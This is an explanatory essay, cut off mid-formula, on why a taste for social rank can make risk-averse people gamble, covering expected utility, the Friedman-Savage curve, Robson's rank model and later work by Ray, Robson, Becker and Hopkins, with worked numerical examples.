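# Concern for rank as a source of risk-seeking preferences

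## Risk aversion, gambling and the idea of rank

Concern for rank is one proposed reason why people who dislike risk sometimes seek it out. Rank is the share of a relevant group (neighbours, colleagues, rival firms) that someone stands above, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. People who value a higher rank for its own sake may take a bet that the money alone would not justify, because a win can move them ahead of more people than a loss would put them behind. Economists first applied the idea to household wealth. The same reasoning could apply to fund managers, scientists racing for priority, states that want to be great powers and companies that want to build advanced AI before anyone else.

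The standard theory of risk does not include rank, and it makes a clear prediction about who gambles.

### Why concave utility rules out fair gambles

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat assumed that a gamble is worth its expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, recounts a counterexample that Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected value (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play once. Gabriel Cramer and Nicholas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli each resolved this by proposing that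 a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much as a gain of $1,000. In their view, people value a gamble by its expected utility, which is the average of each outcome's utility (what the resulting wealth is worth to them) weighted by its probability. For a player with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, Machina puts the value of the game at about $9.

Suppose an agent owns 100 and has utility equal to the square root of wealth, so that keeping the 100 gives a utility of 10. A coin toss for 50 is a fair gamble, meaning that its expected gain is zero. It would leave the agent with either 150 or 50, which give utilities of 12.25 and 7.07. The average is 9.66, less than 10, so the agent declines. A certain 93.3 also gives a utility of 9.66, so an agent already committed to the toss would pay up to 6.7 to get out of it, just as people pay to insure against losses.

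Nothing turns on the square root. Utility is concave when it rises with wealth by ever smaller steps, and a concave curve never goes above a straight line that touches it at one point. Draw that line at current wealth w. For any gain or loss x,

u(w + x) ≤ u(w) + u′(w)x,

where u′(w) is the slope of the curve at w. Now average both sides over the possible outcomes. In a fair gamble x averages zero, the last term vanishes, and expected utility cannot exceed u(w). If the curve bends everywhere, any real risk pushes expected utility strictly lower. So the agent refuses every fair gamble over wealth, whatever the stakes and the odds, and has still more reason to refuse an unfair one.

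In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the expected-utility rule from conditions on preference. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer 2004) gives a common version with three conditions. The first is that people can put all gambles in a consistent order. The second is that, for any three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The third, known as independence, is that a component two gambles share makes no difference to the choice between them. Machina reviews a long run of experiments in which people's choices systematically violate independence. Expected utility therefore serves here more as a benchmark than as a description of how people choose, but much of the theory of status and risk rests on it.

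### People who insure and gamble

Many people insure their houses and also buy lottery tickets, even though a ticket is worth less on average than its price because the organiser keeps part of the takings. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage addressed this puzzle in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948). In a passage that Starmer quotes, they say that the economist Alfred Marshall kept diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, and gave up utility maximisation as an account of risky choice. Friedman and Savage instead kept utility maximisation and let marginal utility rise over part of the range of incomes.

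The Friedman-Savage utility curve is concave at low wealth, convex (each extra unit of wealth adds more utility than the last) over a middle stretch, and concave again at high wealth. Pryor (1976), in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective*, explains it with two fair gambles that have the same losing outcome. The first offers a modest win, and its expected utility is lower than that of not gambling. The second offers a much bigger win at longer odds, and its expected utility is higher than that of not gambling because the win lies beyond the convex stretch. The same person therefore turns down the first gamble, a coin toss, and buys the second, a lottery ticket, while still insuring against large losses on the lower concave part.

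Why should anyone's utility look like this? Friedman and Savage read the two concave segments as two social classes and the convex segment as the passage between them. Extra income that only improves a family's standing within its class has diminishing marginal utility. Extra income that lifts the family into the next class gives it "a new social and economic status", in the words that Pryor quotes, and has increasing marginal utility. (Readers who go to the original should know that its authors use "convex" and "concave" the opposite way round from modern economists.)

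Suppose the square-root agent enters the higher class at a wealth of 200, and membership adds 2 to utility. The agent still refuses the toss for 50, because winning would raise wealth only to 150. A fair ticket that loses 5 with probability 20/21 and wins 100 with probability 1/21 has an expected utility of 9.96 from wealth alone, so the agent would refuse it, but the class bonus raises this to 10.05, and the agent buys. The same agent would also pay up to 2.9 to insure against a one-in-twenty chance of losing 50, although the expected loss is only 2.5.

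Real class boundaries are blurrier than that. Buschena and Zilberman (1992), in *Risk Attitudes Over Wealth Under Discrete Status Levels*, let the probability H of holding the higher status rise gradually with wealth. Write U₁ and U₂ for the utility of wealth at the lower and the higher status. Utility over wealth alone is then V = (1 − H)U₁ + HU₂, and its curvature has three parts:

V″ = [(1 − H)U₁″ + HU₂″] + 2H′(U₂′ − U₁′) + H″(U₂ − U₁).

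The bracketed term represents ordinary risk aversion within a class and is negative. The middle term is positive if a dollar is worth more to someone of higher status. The last term is positive while the chance of promotion rises at an increasing rate, and negative when it rises at a decreasing rate. Where the positive terms outweigh the rest, the curve is convex and the agent gambles. Buschena and Zilberman say that whether this happens at any given level of wealth is an empirical question.

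Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, assume that income is worth more to people with high status, because status gives them access to costly clubs, friends and goods that are closed to people of low status. They concede that a desire for status alone could produce gambling without this assumption. But the winners of the best lottery would then have higher status and no more consumption than the losers, which is hard to reconcile with how people of high status live. The clubs also make it harder to distinguish a taste for rank from a desire for its rewards, which matters later, since someone who wants status for the sake of the clubs may not care about rank itself.

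Starmer quotes Friedman and Savage's defence that people behave as if they compared expected utilities, and that only the accuracy of the predictions counts. Friedman and Savage did not think that people consult a wiggly utility curve before they buy a lottery ticket.

Pryor tested one such prediction on 60 precapitalist societies, coding most of them as they stood in the later nineteenth century. If people gamble in order to change class, gambling should be more common where the classes are further apart. Gambling, scored from 0 to 2 for its presence and importance, was 0.24 points higher (standard error 0.07) for each step up a five-point scale of inequality, after controlling for location in North America, the use of money and dependence on nomadic herds. Herding peoples, for whom a bad loss could mean a herd too small to live on, gambled less. The correlation is respectable, but Pryor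 did all the coding himself, and the argument depends on his assumption that gambling was one of the few easy ways to move up. The correlation also cannot distinguish a wish for status from a wish for the benefits status brings.

### Objections to the curve

Appelbaum and Katz (1981), in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, call the curve "ad hoc". Any behaviour at all follows from tastes if the theorist may bend the tastes to fit. They get the same shape from an agent who is averse to risk over final wealth everywhere. Someone with few assets has no collateral, borrows on bad terms and cannot cover the fixed costs of a good investment. Over a middle range, then, the rate of return R rises with the amount A that the agent has to invest. Final wealth is W = A(1 + R), and the curvature of utility as a function of A is

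U″·(W′)² + U′·(2R′ + AR″).

The first term is negative, but the second can be positive and large enough to outweigh it. A person who bets her savings to raise the capital for a shop may therefore have the same curve as one who bets to join the middle class. Anyone who attributes the gamble to status has to rule out motives like opening the shop.

In *The Utility of Wealth* (1952), Harry Markowitz objected that Friedman and Savage had tied the bends in the utility curve to particular amounts of wealth. Their curve implied that a person in the middle of the convex stretch should welcome large even-money bets, and that a person well past it should never buy a lottery ticket. Markowitz instead measured utility from a person's customary wealth, so the bends move when that wealth changes, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute's summary of a talk on the paper. Scholten and Read describe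 the informal survey behind this in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*. People preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but preferred a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. The pattern reversed for losses. When Scholten and Read tested such choices on a larger scale, a majority behaved as Markowitz said over gains, but over losses people fell into five groups.

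Markowitz defines utility over gains and losses from customary wealth, which allows both rich and poor people to buy lottery tickets but drops social class from the explanation. There is a case for keeping class and defining the boundary between classes by relative wealth instead of a fixed dollar amount. If everyone's wealth doubled, a fixed dollar boundary would put a large part of the population in a higher class, even though nobody's rank had changed.

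With the class boundary at 200 and the bonus of 2, every square-root agent who owns between about 70 and 200 gains from a fair gamble that ends at one of those two points. An agent with 100 does best with a 23 per cent chance of 200 and a 77 per cent chance of 70. After everyone in this range has gambled, nobody is left between the two points and nobody has a reason to gamble again. Taken literally, the curve predicts an empty middle and a single round of gambling, whereas real countries have crowded middles and people who buy a lottery ticket every week. Fresh gains and losses could refill the gap, but adding them would be an ad hoc fix. Becker and colleagues embrace the emptying of the middle, and in their model risky activities turn quite different starting distributions of income into the same unequal one.

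### Rank and distance from the average

One way to model a boundary that moves with other people's wealth is to put relative position directly into the utility function. Many writers do this by comparing a person's wealth with the average. This comparison implies quite different behavior under risk from concern for rank, although the two seem similar.

Caring about relative income does not by itself make anyone gamble. Suppose the average wealth is 100, the same as the agent's, and utility is the square root of wealth divided by the average. Every utility in the coin toss is then a tenth of what it was. Staying put gives 1 and the toss gives 0.966, so the agent still refuses. One small agent's winnings do not change the average, so dividing by it only changes the units. For any concave u and fixed average m, the second derivative of u(w/m) is u″(w/m)/m², which is still negative. Subtracting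 the average only shifts the curve sideways, and adding a concave utility of relative wealth to a concave utility of own wealth gives a concave sum. A theorist can make utility convex in the ratio, but that assumes the appetite for risk, and Appelbaum and Katz's complaint applies again.

Rank depends on how much other people own. Suppose the agent has 100 neighbours: 40 own less than 90, none owns between 90 and 100, 30 own between 100 and 110, and 30 own more. A fair toss for 10 moves the agent's wealth up or down by a tenth of the average. A win raises the agent's rank from 0.40 to 0.70, while a loss leaves it at 0.40. The toss therefore lowers expected utility of wealth by 0.0125 and raises expected rank by 0.15. The agent accepts if rising from the bottom rank to the top is worth more than about 0.084 on the same utility scale and each step up counts equally. If those 30 neighbours were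 just below the agent instead of just above, the same taste for rank would make the agent more cautious than before.

Rank also doesn't change if everyone's wealth doubles overnight, or rises by any other common proportion. The economist Arthur Robson later showed that concern for rank can generate the whole concave–convex–concave curve, even if the utility of wealth itself has no convex stretch.

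### Other causes of risk-taking

A person who gambles while trailing others may not care about rank for its own sake, because at least five other causes can produce the same behaviour.

A reward for rank is money, mates, funding or power that people receive according to their rank. It gives even someone who does not care about rank itself a reason to gamble for a higher one. Such rewards are hard to exclude outside the laboratory because high rank usually brings some of them.

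Reference dependence means that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as current wealth or a target, and take more risk when they are below it. A trader who has lost money that day may double his stakes to break even, without considering what his colleagues have earned.

Limited liability lets a gambler keep the winnings while creditors, shareholders or the public bear part of the losses. A bet with a negative expected gain overall can then have a positive expected gain for the gambler.

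Overweighting a small probability means treating an unlikely outcome as though it were more likely. In prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, this makes people more inclined to gamble on rare gains and to insure against rare losses, the combination that had puzzled Friedman and Savage.

Overconfidence is an inflated belief in one's own ability or chances. An overconfident founder with concave utility accepts a bad bet because she mistakes it for a good one, though her attitude to risk may be ordinary.

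## How a taste for rank makes a risk-averse person gamble

The agent with 100 neighbours gambled because many of them stood just above the agent and few just below. *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (Robson 1990) works out the general condition under which this happens. *Econometrica* published the finished article as *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (Robson 1992).

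Everyone in Robson's model has the same utility function U(w, N), which increases with both wealth w and rank N. When rank is fixed, utility is concave in wealth, so a person whose rank could never change would refuse every fair gamble.

Rank does change with wealth, however. Let F(w) be the share of the population that owns less than w, and let the density f(w) be the slope of F. The density measures how tightly people are packed around a given level of wealth, and so how much rank an extra dollar buys there. Putting N = F(w) into the utility function gives

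V(w) = U(w, F(w)).

The function V is reduced-form utility, which expresses utility in terms of wealth alone by including the effect of the rank that each level of wealth brings. One person's bets are too small to alter the wealth distribution F, so she compares gambles by their expected V. She accepts small fair gambles where V is convex and refuses them where it is concave.

### The four terms

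Differentiating V once gives V′ = U_w + U_N f, where the subscripts mark partial derivatives. An extra dollar has a value of its own, and it also buys some rank. Differentiating again gives

V″ = U_ww + 2U_wN f + U_NN f² + U_N f′.

The first term, U_ww, reflects ordinary risk aversion and is always negative. The second is positive if a higher rank makes an extra dollar worth more, which follows from the assumption that Becker and colleagues make about clubs that admit only people of high status. The third is negative if each further step up the ranking is worth less than the last, and positive if people care most about the steps near the top.

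The last term multiplies U_N, the marginal utility of rank, by f′, the rate at which the density of people changes as wealth rises. Since people like rank, U_N is positive and the term has the same sign as f′. If the density rises fast enough, this term outweighs the others whatever their signs, and V is convex.

Buschena and Zilberman's formula for two status levels has the same structure. If utility is linear in rank, replacing H, their probability of holding the higher status, with F turns one formula into the other. F can be measured from population data, whereas theorists could choose where H curves.

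The simplest version adds the two concerns together: U = u(w) + kN. Here k is the utility of going from the bottom rank to the top with wealth unchanged. The second and third terms vanish, which leaves

V″ = u″ + kf′.

### A coin toss at a wealth of 50

Suppose an agent has wealth of 50 and utility u = ln w, and can bet 10 on a fair coin toss. Her rank is 0.30 now, and it would be 0.50 at a wealth of 60 and 0.20 at a wealth of 40.

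The toss lowers her expected utility of wealth by ln 50 − ½(ln 60 + ln 40) = 0.0204. Her expected rank is ½(0.50 + 0.20) = 0.35, a gain of 0.05. She therefore accepts if 0.05k exceeds 0.0204, that is, if k is above about 0.41. With logarithmic utility, a k of 0.41 means that moving from the lowest rank to the highest is worth as much to her as a 50 per cent rise in wealth.

The formula gives nearly the same answer. Each unit of wealth adds 0.01 to her rank between 40 and 50, and 0.02 between 50 and 60, so f′ is about 0.001. At a wealth of 50, u″ is −1/2500, or −0.0004, so V″ is positive when k exceeds 0.40. The answers differ slightly because the formula applies to very small bets, and she is betting a fifth of her wealth.

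She may gamble even if each step up in rank matters less to her than the last. If she values rank in this way, as k√N, the threshold rises to about 0.69, and she still gambles above it. If she values it as kN², so that later steps matter more, the threshold falls to 0.37. Ray and Robson (2012), in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking*, describe the earlier model as one in which utility is concave in wealth and convex in status. Convexity in status encourages gambling, but a density that rises steeply enough can make her gamble without it.

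### Who gambles

If the distribution of wealth is single-peaked, its density rises up to the mode, the most common level of wealth, and falls after it. In the additive case, kf′ is therefore positive only below the mode, so V can be convex only there. Robson also assumes that u bends very sharply near zero, which keeps the poorest cautious. If k is large enough, V is concave at the bottom, convex over a stretch below the mode and concave above that stretch. Friedman and Savage drew a curve of this shape to explain why the same people insure and gamble, and here it arises even though u, the utility of wealth, has no convex stretch.

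Robson says that the appetite for risk is confined to the lower half of the distribution, but strictly his argument confines it to people below the mode. For incomes the difference rarely matters, because a long upper tail usually pulls the median above the mode. More importantly, a large bet can attract someone just outside the convex stretch if its outcomes reach across it. Also, if money is worth more at a higher rank, the second term of the formula can make V convex at or even above the mode.

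The convex stretch of the utility curve moves with the wealth distribution when everyone gets richer. If all wealth in the coin-toss example doubles, the agent owns 100 and tosses for 20. Her possible ranks are unchanged. With logarithmic utility, the expected utility she loses by tossing is also unchanged, so she makes the same choice at the same k. This holds exactly only for logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, the threshold would rise from 0.72 to 1.01, because the utility at stake in money grows while the value of rank stays the same. Even so, the model avoids the problem that general growth creates when the convex stretch has a fixed dollar boundary.

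The rank model can also leave some people in the middle of the wealth distribution. Friedman and Savage's utility curve is fixed, so it stays convex over the same range of wealth however many people gamble their way out of that range. In the rank model, their departure changes the curve. As people leave, the density rises less steeply, and the appetite for risk can disappear while some people are still there. Robson names the possible survival of a middle class as a key difference from models in which people care only about their own wealth.

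### Stable distributions

A distribution of wealth is stable if nobody in it wants to take a fair gamble, which requires V to be concave throughout. In the additive case with logarithmic utility, this means the slope of the density can't exceed 1/(kw²) at any wealth w. A density that falls throughout, with many poor people and progressively fewer rich ones, always meets this condition. Robson calls such distributions pyramidal and suggests that feudal societies had them. They are stable because there are fewer people at higher levels of wealth, so a win moves a person past fewer people than an equal loss would put ahead of her.

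A nearly equal distribution of wealth fails the test. Suppose everyone owns between 49 and 51, and the density rises steadily to a peak at 50 and then falls steadily. Someone with 49.5 outranks an eighth of the population. If she bets 0.5 on a fair coin toss, she ends up at either the bottom or the middle, so her expected rank doubles to a quarter. The toss lowers her expected utility of wealth by about 0.00005, and she accepts it if k is above 0.0004, a thousandth of what the first coin toss required. A narrower distribution lowers the threshold further, so any taste for rank makes somebody gamble if the distribution is narrow enough.

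If everyone owns 50 and ties count as middle rank, a symmetrical toss no longer raises expected rank. But a 99 per cent chance of winning 0.10 against a 1 per cent chance of losing 9.90 is also a fair gamble, and it raises expected rank from 0.5 to 0.99. Here a person who wants rank favours a bet with negative skewness, meaning a small chance of a large loss, the reverse of a lottery ticket. Whether people who want rank prefer long shots depends on how much the others own.

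### What a winner takes from the others

Ranks always average one half, so nobody can rise unless others fall. If the agent wins the first coin toss in a town of 100 people, she passes 20 of them and each drops a place. If she loses, 10 people each move up a place. On average she gains five places and the rest of the town loses five between them. With k equal to 1, the toss is worth 0.030 to her, a gain of 0.05 from rank minus a loss of 0.0204 from wealth. Her neighbours lose 0.05 in total, which cancels her gain from rank, so the town as a whole is worse off by 0.0204.

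The gambler counts the places she expects to gain and ignores those that others expect to lose. Economists call this uncompensated effect on others an externality. In the additive case, fair gambling always lowers the sum of utilities, because total rank stays the same while wealth becomes more unequal among people who all have concave utility for it.

Even so, a ban would not make everyone better off, because it would take away a gamble that some people want. The stricter test is Pareto efficiency, which an arrangement meets if no alternative would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Robson builds an example that fails this test even though everyone takes part willingly. People in a narrow band of wealth, where the density of the wealth distribution rises steeply, take a fair bet. The rest of the population takes the other side in small slices, and each person receives a small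 premium for bearing the risk. The gamblers want the bet enough to fund these premiums by accepting slightly worse terms, but nobody is compensated for lost rank.

Robson then proves that everyone would prefer an arrangement in which the bet goes ahead slightly less often and a redistribution of wealth compensates those who wanted the bet. Gambling is a wasteful way to assign ranks because it also puts people's wealth at risk, which they dislike. The proof requires the original distribution to be efficient, which it always is in the additive case.

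If money and rank are complements, the conclusion can reverse. An extra dollar may then be worth more to people of slightly higher rank, and it often is when wealth is nearly equal. Robson shows that a suitable lottery over money and rank can make everyone in such a group better off, as judged before the draw. Also, when losers fall in rank, other people move up, and nobody pays the losers for that benefit. Ray and Robson therefore say that the earlier model allows too much gambling or "perhaps even too little of it".

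### Robson's tax and subsidy

The working paper also derives a tax that makes gamblers count the effect on others. On each extra dollar that a winner keeps, the tax is

t′(w) = U_N f / U_w.

The numerator is the utility that others lose as the winner moves past them, and dividing by U_w converts it into money. A loser receives a payment, calculated the same way, for the places he gives up. With the tax in force, the marginal value of a gambler's winnings is U_w alone, as if rank did not matter. If the original distribution is efficient, people again refuse every fair gamble.

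In the coin-toss example with k equal to 1, and with people spread evenly between the three levels of wealth, the agent would pay 5.1 in tax on a win of 10 and get back 3.2 after a loss of 10. The tax changes the toss's effect on her expected utility from a gain of 0.030 to a loss of 0.012, so she declines the toss and the tax raises no money.

She would pay more on a win than she got back on a loss because winning moves her through a part of the distribution with more people in it. This is true of anyone below the mode, so the scheme is a net tax on their fair bets. Above the mode, it is a net subsidy if the density falls quickly enough. Robson reports Ted Bergstrom's suggestion that this may be why universities have departments of finance rather than departments of bingo. He also remarks that lottery taxes, which fall heavily on the poor, may be less inappropriate than they look.

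The additive case gives limited support for taxing poor people's bets. To justify the tax on these grounds, a government would need to know k and be right that the losers mind losing rank and not something else.

### Rank or distance

This mechanism depends on people caring about how many others they rank above. If they care instead about how far they are above or below others, f′ drops out of the formula and this reason to gamble disappears.

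*Cardinal Sins*, a paper on conspicuous consumption, reports considerable evidence that richer neighbours make people worse off, and finds existing models of relative concerns, including those based on rank, hard to reconcile with most of the evidence on such comparisons. If a neighbour who is already richer than you doubles her wealth, your rank relative to her doesn't change, so you should not mind if you care only about rank, but you will if you care about the gap. Evidence that richer neighbours make people worse off fits either motive, and only changes that widen a gap without any overtaking can distinguish them. People may well care about both, in which case the concern for rank can still produce gambling, but with a smaller k than their total concern for relative position would suggest.

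### How strong the taste would have to be

Robson's result holds only if k is large enough, and he does not estimate k. If utility is logarithmic and wealth follows a lognormal distribution, a standard single-peaked shape with a long upper tail, then V is convex somewhere only if k exceeds the smallest value of 1/(w²f′) below the mode. That minimum depends only on how unequal the distribution is.

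| Wealth at the 84th percentile, as a multiple of the median | k above which someone gambles | Increase in wealth worth as much as rising from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.7 | 107-fold |
| 1.65 | 1.8 | 6-fold |
| 1.35 | 0.51 | 1.7-fold |

In the most unequal of the three populations, people gamble for rank only if rising from bottom to top is worth as much to them as a hundredfold increase in wealth, which is hard to believe of people comparing themselves with a whole country. In the most equal population, a fairly ordinary wish to get ahead is enough. Real distributions also have clusters, and a cluster just above someone can lower the threshold, as it did in the first coin toss.

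The model's predictions depend heavily on the reference group. Robson ranks each person within the wealth distribution of the whole population. If people compare themselves with colleagues or close rivals instead, F and f should describe that group, whose wealth is probably much less spread out. A surgeon who is rich by national standards may be below the mode among surgeons and so have a strong reason to gamble. This makes the model more plausible, but it no longer predicts that gamblers are poor by national standards. It also becomes harder to refute, because a researcher who can choose the reference group afterwards can usually find one in which the gambler had slightly less wealth than many other members.

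Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and risk-taking behaviour*, presents evidence against the model as applied to whole countries. He reads Robson and later writers as predicting the most risk-taking at middle incomes, but an American study found that demand for lottery tickets was highest at low incomes. This conflicts with the model less than it seems to, because in the lognormal populations above, the first people to gamble as k rises are around the tenth percentile. But the model implies caution at the very bottom, so an additive taste for rank cannot explain lottery tickets bought there.

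Hopkins's other objection is harder to answer. Near-equality of wealth should encourage gambling, but he cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which risk-taking was higher where inequality was higher. This isn't decisive, because taking more risks also makes people more unequal. Hopkins proposes that a wider gap between the best and worst rewards people compete for causes both. In his model, a wider gap makes the poorest more willing to gamble, though greater equality of initial wealth still encourages risk-taking, as it does in Robson's.

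His explanation relies on rewards for rank, which are indistinguishable from a taste for rank in Robson's algebra. Robson suggests that the taste may have evolved from such a reward, as when the caveman who killed the largest mammoth won the best dinner companion. If wealth still attracts partners in this way, he says, a concern for rank is perfectly rational today. In either case k is positive and the same people gamble. But abolishing the rewards would not change a taste for rank, while it would remove the motive of someone who wants rank only for what it brings.

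## What happens when everyone can gamble for rank

In Robson's model, each gambler treats other people's wealth as fixed. But if her neighbours care as much about rank and can take the same bets, their wins and losses change how many people she would pass by winning. Gambling should continue until the distribution of wealth is stable and then stop, but every generation gambles. Ray and Robson explain why by adding a concern for rank to an ordinary model of economic growth.

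### Why the gambling starts again

The model contains a very large number of families. In each generation, a family can exchange its wealth for any fair gamble. It then consumes part of what it has and invests the rest, which becomes the next generation's wealth. People care about how much they consume and how they rank in consumption.

Investment has diminishing returns. The first year of a child's schooling, for example, adds more to later income than the fifteenth. Poor families gain more than rich ones from each extra unit they invest, so wealth converges over the generations, as it does in standard growth theory. If nobody gambled, consumption would converge too. Gambling for rank would then be most attractive, because when everyone consumes almost the same amount, a tiny increase lifts a person past almost everybody else.

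In the long run, every family invests the same amount and starts each generation with the same wealth. Each generation then gambles with the part it has set aside for consumption. Winners spend their winnings, so their children start with the same wealth as the losers' children and gamble in turn.

This result depends on convergence. Ray and Robson also study a case in which returns do not diminish and people care only about rank. Every family then consumes the same fraction of its wealth and keeps its rank forever, and nobody gambles. Ray and Robson concede that these assumptions are implausible and use them only to isolate the effect of convergence.

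In the main model, children of the rich start level with everyone else, which is not usually true. Ray and Robson suggest that uninsurable differences in ability would keep families unequal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that gambling would persist if these differences had a small enough effect. Large inherited differences could remove much of the crowding that makes people gamble.

### An example with an equal start

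Suppose utility is 2√c + s, where c is consumption and s is rank, and everyone has 17/6, or about 2.83, to consume. If nobody gambles, everyone ties at a rank of 1/2, so each person's utility is 2√(17/6) + 1/2, or about 3.87.

Suppose one of them is offered a bet that pays 1 per cent with probability 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, and otherwise takes everything. The bet is fair, because 1.01 times 1/1.01 is 1. If she wins, she consumes 2.86 and ranks above everyone else, with a utility of 4.38. If she loses, she has nothing, ranks last and has a utility of zero. Her expected utility is 4.38/1.01, or about 4.34, so she accepts. The extra 1 per cent of consumption adds only 0.017 to her utility, so nearly all the appeal comes from breaking the tie.

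An even-money toss for 1 per cent would not help her, because she would be as likely to finish last as first. She needs a bet that she will probably win, and a fair bet can offer a 99 per cent chance of winning only if the remaining 1 per cent carries a large loss. The loss need not be total, and she would do slightly better, at 4.35, with a bet that carried about a one-in-eighty chance of losing 78 per cent of her consumption. But near equality the tempting bets all combine a likely small gain with a small chance of a ruinous loss that falls on the gambler alone. Ray and Robson leave open how people would treat a risk that hits everyone at once.

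Not everyone can get ahead this way. If they all took the 1 per cent bet, 99 per cent of them would tie again at 2.86, and each would have an expected utility of 3.85, slightly worse than if nobody had bet. Someone would then try a 2 per cent bet. The process can end only when people's consumption is so spread out that nobody gains by another bet.

At that point reduced-form utility must be a straight line over the range of the gambles. People would gamble more wherever it curved upwards, and would refuse the bets that keep them spread out if it curved downwards. The line's slope must also equal the slope of utility for someone at the very bottom, since a sudden increase in slope there would attract new bets.

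In this example the lowest consumption is 1, where rank is zero, utility is 2 and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1. The line is therefore 2 + (c − 1), or c + 1. Write F(c) for the share of people who consume less than c. Setting 2√c + F(c) equal to c + 1 gives

F(c) = (√c − 1)².

This rises from 0 at a consumption of 1 to 1 at a consumption of 4, and average consumption is 17/6, as it must be if all the gambles are fair. The density of people rises throughout the range just fast enough to offset the curvature of 2√c, so the two terms in the formula V″ = u″ + kf′ from Robson's additive case, with k equal to 1, cancel at every point.

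Each person's expected utility is now 17/6 + 1 = 3.83. Someone who keeps her 17/6 while the others gamble also gets 3.83, because her rank is then 0.47. Ray and Robson acknowledge that people in this equilibrium do not strictly prefer to gamble, unlike the gamblers of Friedman and Savage. But if many people abstained, they would form a cluster, and someone in it could again raise her expected utility by gambling to get out.

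The bet that risks everything for a 1 per cent gain has lost its appeal and is now worth 3.82, because a small win no longer moves a person past many others. Nobody in this equilibrium ends with less than 1, about a third of what they started with, and people would insure against any accident that might take them lower. How tempting it is to risk everything for a small gain therefore depends on how tightly people are bunched, and gambling spreads them out.

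The result also does not depend on how utility curves in rank. Suppose people value rank as s² instead of s and start with 7/3. They still spread out between 1 and 4, but F(c) is now √c − 1. The distribution adjusts until the line is straight, whatever the curvature, but the shape of the distribution does depend on the curvature. With s², average consumption is 2.33 and the median is 2.25. With s, the average is 2.83 and the median is 2.91, which is unrealistic because a few large consumers pull the average above the median in a real economy. Ray and Robson recognise this problem and point out that utility convex in status can produce the realistic order. Their theory can therefore explain why people gamble without an assumption about curvature, but it probably needs one to explain how unequal they end up.

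The rank explanation also does little to predict which gambles a particular person takes, since any fair bet within the range is as good as any other. Ray and Robson mention state lotteries, new restaurants, professional basketball and the lower ranks of drug gangs, where members risk prison and death for roughly the minimum wage. These are mostly long shots, but in the example the luckiest person gains only 41 per cent, and a bigger win would be wasted because nobody is left to overtake. Ray and Robson admit that people may enter such careers because they overestimate their chances, but like that the rank explanation doesn't depend on that mistake.

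### Whether the gambling is wasteful

Everyone in the example would be better off if nobody gambled. Each person would give up about 2 per cent of her consumption for a ban, since consuming 2.78 for certain with a rank of 1/2 is worth 3.83 to her, the same as the gamble. She would also want an exemption for herself, worth 4.34, so the ban would need enforcement.

Ray and Robson prove that the equilibrium is inefficient even when utility is convex in rank and some gambling would be worthwhile. In an efficient arrangement, an extra unit of consumption is worth the same at every rank. Otherwise, people who didn't yet know their ranks would all agree to move some consumption from ranks where it is worth less to ranks where it is worth more. Gambling for rank doesn't equalize these values, because few people end up near the bottom of the range. Someone slightly above the bottom has more consumption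 but hardly any more rank, so an extra unit is worth less to her. In the example, it is worth 1 at the bottom and 1/2 at the top.

Becker and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their main model, gambling produces exactly the distribution of consumption and status that a utilitarian planner, who maximizes the sum of utilities, would choose. They assume that status raises the marginal utility of consumption and that people buy status in a market. The number of positions at each level of status is fixed, and every position has a price. People first gamble with their incomes and then decide how much status to buy.

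An example with two people and two positions shows why people gamble for rank. Let utility be 2√c in the high position and √c in the low one, and let the two people share 10 units of consumption. If their incomes are equal, the price of the high position rises until neither minds who takes it. The buyer then consumes 2 and the other person 8, and each has a utility of 2.83. Both would prefer to toss a coin for enough extra income to let the winner buy the high position and still consume 8, leaving 2 for the loser. This gives each an expected utility of 3.54. A utilitarian planner would choose the same split, because an extra unit of consumption then adds the same utility for each person. Equal consumption would give an average utility of only 3.35.

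In this market, anyone who rises at another person's expense must pay for it, whereas winners in Ray and Robson's model push others down the ranking without compensating them. To test how much this difference matters, Becker and colleagues remove the market and let rank in income determine status. Many different starting distributions still lead to the same final one, but it generally no longer matches the planner's choice and may be more or less unequal. The market in status therefore explains why the two models reach opposite conclusions. The link between status and the value of consumption explains why winners also consume more than losers.

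Becker and colleagues suggest that people can trade status indirectly through goods such as gold and diamonds, if they rank one another by how much of these goods they own. Someone who wants to rise must buy from someone who will then own less. They show that this gives the same result as selling positions openly, provided the good is in fixed supply and has no other use. If people can produce more of it, they waste effort doing so. These conditions are narrow and leave out much of what people compete over, such as the race to publish a scientific result, where the loser gets no payment from the winner.

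Becker and colleagues also argue that gambling would undo attempts to equalise incomes beyond a certain point, although redistribution would still narrow the gap in people's prospects before they gamble. They suggest that such gambling helps to explain why incomes are more unequal in the United States, where people can more easily buy their way up, than in Europe, where they inherit more of their status. They do not test this, and many other differences between the United States and Europe could explain why inequality differs.

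### Competing for ranked rewards

Hopkins studies a tournament in which the best performer receives the best reward, the second best receives the next, and so on. The reward s could be status or a marriage partner. People begin with different amounts of wealth z, and each spends part of it on performance and consumes the rest, c. Performance might mean long hours, lobbying or conspicuous spending, and it has no value in itself. Utility U(c, s) is concave in both consumption and the reward, and people may take fair gambles before the tournament begins.

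Richer competitors spend more on performance, so people finish in order of wealth. Let S(z) be the reward that someone with wealth z obtains. Its slope S′ measures how much better a reward a little more wealth secures. The curvature of utility as a function of wealth is then

U″ = U_cc + S′(U_cs − U_cc U_s/U_c),

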